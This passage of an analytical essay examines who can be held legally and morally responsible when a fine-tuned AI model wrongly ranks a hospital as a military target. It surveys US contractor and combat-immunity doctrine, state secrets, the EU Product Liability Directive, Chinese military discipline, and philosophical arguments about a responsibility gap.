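British law is a little more open to claims about decisions made before a battle. The government has "combat immunity" from negligence claims over active operations, but in *Smith v Ministry of Defence* (2013) the UK Supreme Court allowed soldiers' families to pursue claims about equipment and training. A decision to field an untested model resembles a decision about equipment more than one made under fire. Foreign civilians would still find such a claim much harder to pursue than British soldiers' families did.

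### Suing the suppliers in the United States

The families might sue the companies instead. American suppliers can rely on the government contractor defence, which the Supreme Court created in *Boyle v. United Technologies* in 1988. A Marine helicopter pilot had drowned after a crash, and his father sued the manufacturer because the escape hatch opened outward, as the government's contract required. A supplier escapes liability for a design defect if:

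1. the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
2. the equipment conformed to them; and
3. the supplier warned the government of dangers that the supplier knew about and the government did not.

The government contractor defence depends on precise specifications, but contracts for foundation models rarely describe in detail how the model must behave. In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court majority repeated that the defence generally fails when the government buys a stock product or when the specifications did not address the defect. It also cited an example from *Boyle*, in which the government orders an air conditioner by its cooling capacity and leaves the construction to the manufacturer, who can still be liable for leaving out a safety feature. An order for software that ranks forty buildings in ten seconds is similar because it specifies performance and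 leaves the design to the developer.

Fine-tuning could strengthen the integrator's defence if the Pentagon chose the training examples and approved the method, because the government would then have decided much of the design. If the Pentagon does the fine-tuning itself, the supplier hardly needs the defence for a change it did not make. But the developer would still be answerable for a flaw in the original civilian weights, because the government specified nothing about them.

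**Conformity.** A supplier can easily prove which weights it delivered, but to show that they met the specification, it needs a measurable standard, such as missing no more than one hospital in 1,000 test cases. If the buyer has since fine-tuned the model, the version that ranked the hospital is not the one the supplier delivered. If the buyer used a low-rank adapter, which leaves the original weights unchanged, investigators can remove it and run the request again. The result in the imagined case, 19 runs against six, would be strong evidence that fine-tuning made the model worse at this request, but it would not show how the two versions compare on other requests.

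To use the defense in *Boyle*, a supplier must have warned the government of any danger that the supplier knew about and the government did not. Research on how fine-tuning weakens safety is public, so a developer could argue that the Pentagon already knew of that danger in general. But the developer would have to disclose a specific finding from its own tests, such as that the model often overlooks a single contrary line in a table. The majority in *Boyle* added this condition because suppliers might otherwise gain by hiding risks. However, the condition gives suppliers no reason to look for risks, and it does not cover faults that they cannot see on a sealed network.

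#### Combat and secrecy

Some courts have also protected contractors by analogy with the government's immunity for combat. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Families sued the government and the companies behind the ship's Aegis air defence system, and a federal appeals court rejected both sets of claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992).

The Supreme Court narrowed this protection in *Hencely* in April 2026, by six to three. Winston Hencely, a soldier, suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries when a Taliban operative working for a subcontractor of Fluor blew himself up at an American base in Afghanistan. The Army found that Fluor had failed to supervise the man as its contract required. The majority let Hencely's claim proceed because the military had neither ordered nor authorised that failure. It reasoned that any protection for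 contractors in combat could cover only conduct that can fairly be attributed to the military.

The families will probably lose if they argue that the headquarters should not have struck the hospital, because that challenges a military decision. They have a better chance if the integrator's contract required it to compare the fine-tuned model with the original and it never did. The integrator would answer that the officer's approval caused the deaths. The government's statements in the Anthropic dispute would support this defense. In April, Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote that "operational control" belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company" (Fox News, 2026).

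Even a good claim may fail because the evidence is secret. Under the state secrets privilege, which the Supreme Court recognised in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the government can keep evidence out of court if disclosing it would endanger national security. After Iraqi missiles killed 37 sailors on the frigate USS *Stark* in 1987, the estate of one of them sued the companies behind the ship's defensive weapons, including its automatic gun. An appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case in 1991 because the parties could not try it without secret information. In a case about the hospital, the parties would need the fine-tuned weights, the test results and the request, all of which are probably classified. The dissenters in *Hencely* objected to this kind of trial, in which companies demand sensitive documents and cross-examine commanders.

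### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU's Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must normally prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that the manufacturer was negligent. A court can presume the defect or the causal link when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

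A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, becomes liable as a manufacturer. Where no product safety rule defines "substantial", a change qualifies if it alters the product's performance or purpose in a way the original manufacturer did not foresee and adds to the risk. Turning a civilian assistant into a target-ranking tool would very likely qualify, even though the fine-tuning would fall far below the AI Act's computing threshold for modifiers. The integrator would then be the main defendant. The developer could still be liable for defects already in its model, and it stays responsible for defects introduced by later updates it controls. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is not.

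Unlike the AI Act, the directive has no general exclusion for military products, but it is not a dependable remedy for people hurt in war. A defence ministry that fine-tunes a model for its own use is not supplying a product commercially, so the directive probably does not apply. Families outside the EU would first have to show that an EU country's law governs their claim. A product is defective only if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and no court appears to have decided what safety a bystander is entitled to expect from software meant to select targets.

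### Discipline without public remedies in China

Under China's Criminal Law, commanders and duty officers can go to prison if their neglect of duty has serious consequences, and so can soldiers who cruelly injure innocent residents in a war zone. In practice, the Communist Party's discipline inspectors and the military's own prosecutors decide which cases to pursue, and they publish little. The commander and the political commissar of a PLA unit share leadership, and its Party committee makes major decisions collectively, so it could be hard to tell which individual chose to rely on a model.

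Victims have few ways to hold the PLA accountable. China's courts do not hear administrative suits over acts of state in national defence, and the State Compensation Law covers administrative and judicial bodies but not military operations. China, like the United States, has not joined the International Criminal Court. The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, and no case of harm from one of its adapted models is publicly known, so it is unknown how its inspectors would treat an officer who had trusted a model's bad ranking.

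### Is there a responsibility gap?

Some philosophers think the difficulty would remain even if the gaps in the law were closed. Andreas Matthias, in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), started from the idea that people are responsible only for what they can control. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator of a machine that learns can fully predict its behaviour. Matthias concluded that for some of the machine's actions nobody is responsible in the usual sense.

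Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argued that a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. If an autonomous weapon chooses a wrong target, in his view, no one can fairly be blamed, because the programmers may have warned the buyer that this could happen, the commander did not choose the target, and it makes no sense to punish a machine. He concluded that using such weapons is wrong.

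The hospital case fits neither argument well, because the fine-tuned model's weights stay fixed during use, so engineers can test the same version that the headquarters runs, and because an officer approved the strike. Marcus Schulzke replied to Sparrow in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013) that commanders and developers share responsibility because they set the conditions in which a weapon acts. On this view, they can be responsible without having foreseen the particular mistake, just as a man who lets a badly trained guard dog loose in a playground is to blame for the bite even though he could not have known which child the dog would attack.

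One fair objection is that responsibility for taking a risk differs from responsibility for thirty deaths. When six parties each contributed something small, each may deserve only mild blame, and the total can seem far too little for the harm. The officer is also the easiest person to blame, having signed last. Blaming the officer would be unjust if the commander allowed only 45 seconds and the integrator's screen never showed the line about the hospital.

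Replies like Schulzke's are strongest when nobody tested the adapted model. The argument for a gap depends on people being unable to predict what the machine will do. Here they could have learned much by running the original and fine-tuned models on a few hundred buildings that had changed use, but somebody decided not to. Blame then shifts from the officer towards whoever skipped or waived the test and whoever fielded the model anyway. These people are also the hardest to hold legally responsible, because they did not intend to hit a hospital, they may have had authority to waive the test, and the government is immune from most claims over their decision.

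The argument that there is a responsibility gap is stronger when the model has been thoroughly tested. A model that has passed 3,000 independent tests without a failure may still be wrong in up to 0.1% of cases, and the hospital could be one of them. The commander is responsible for accepting that error rate, but the decision may have been right if the rate was lower than that of human staff. There may then be nobody to punish. The state can still pay the families, and it could promise before the model is used to pay without proof of fault.
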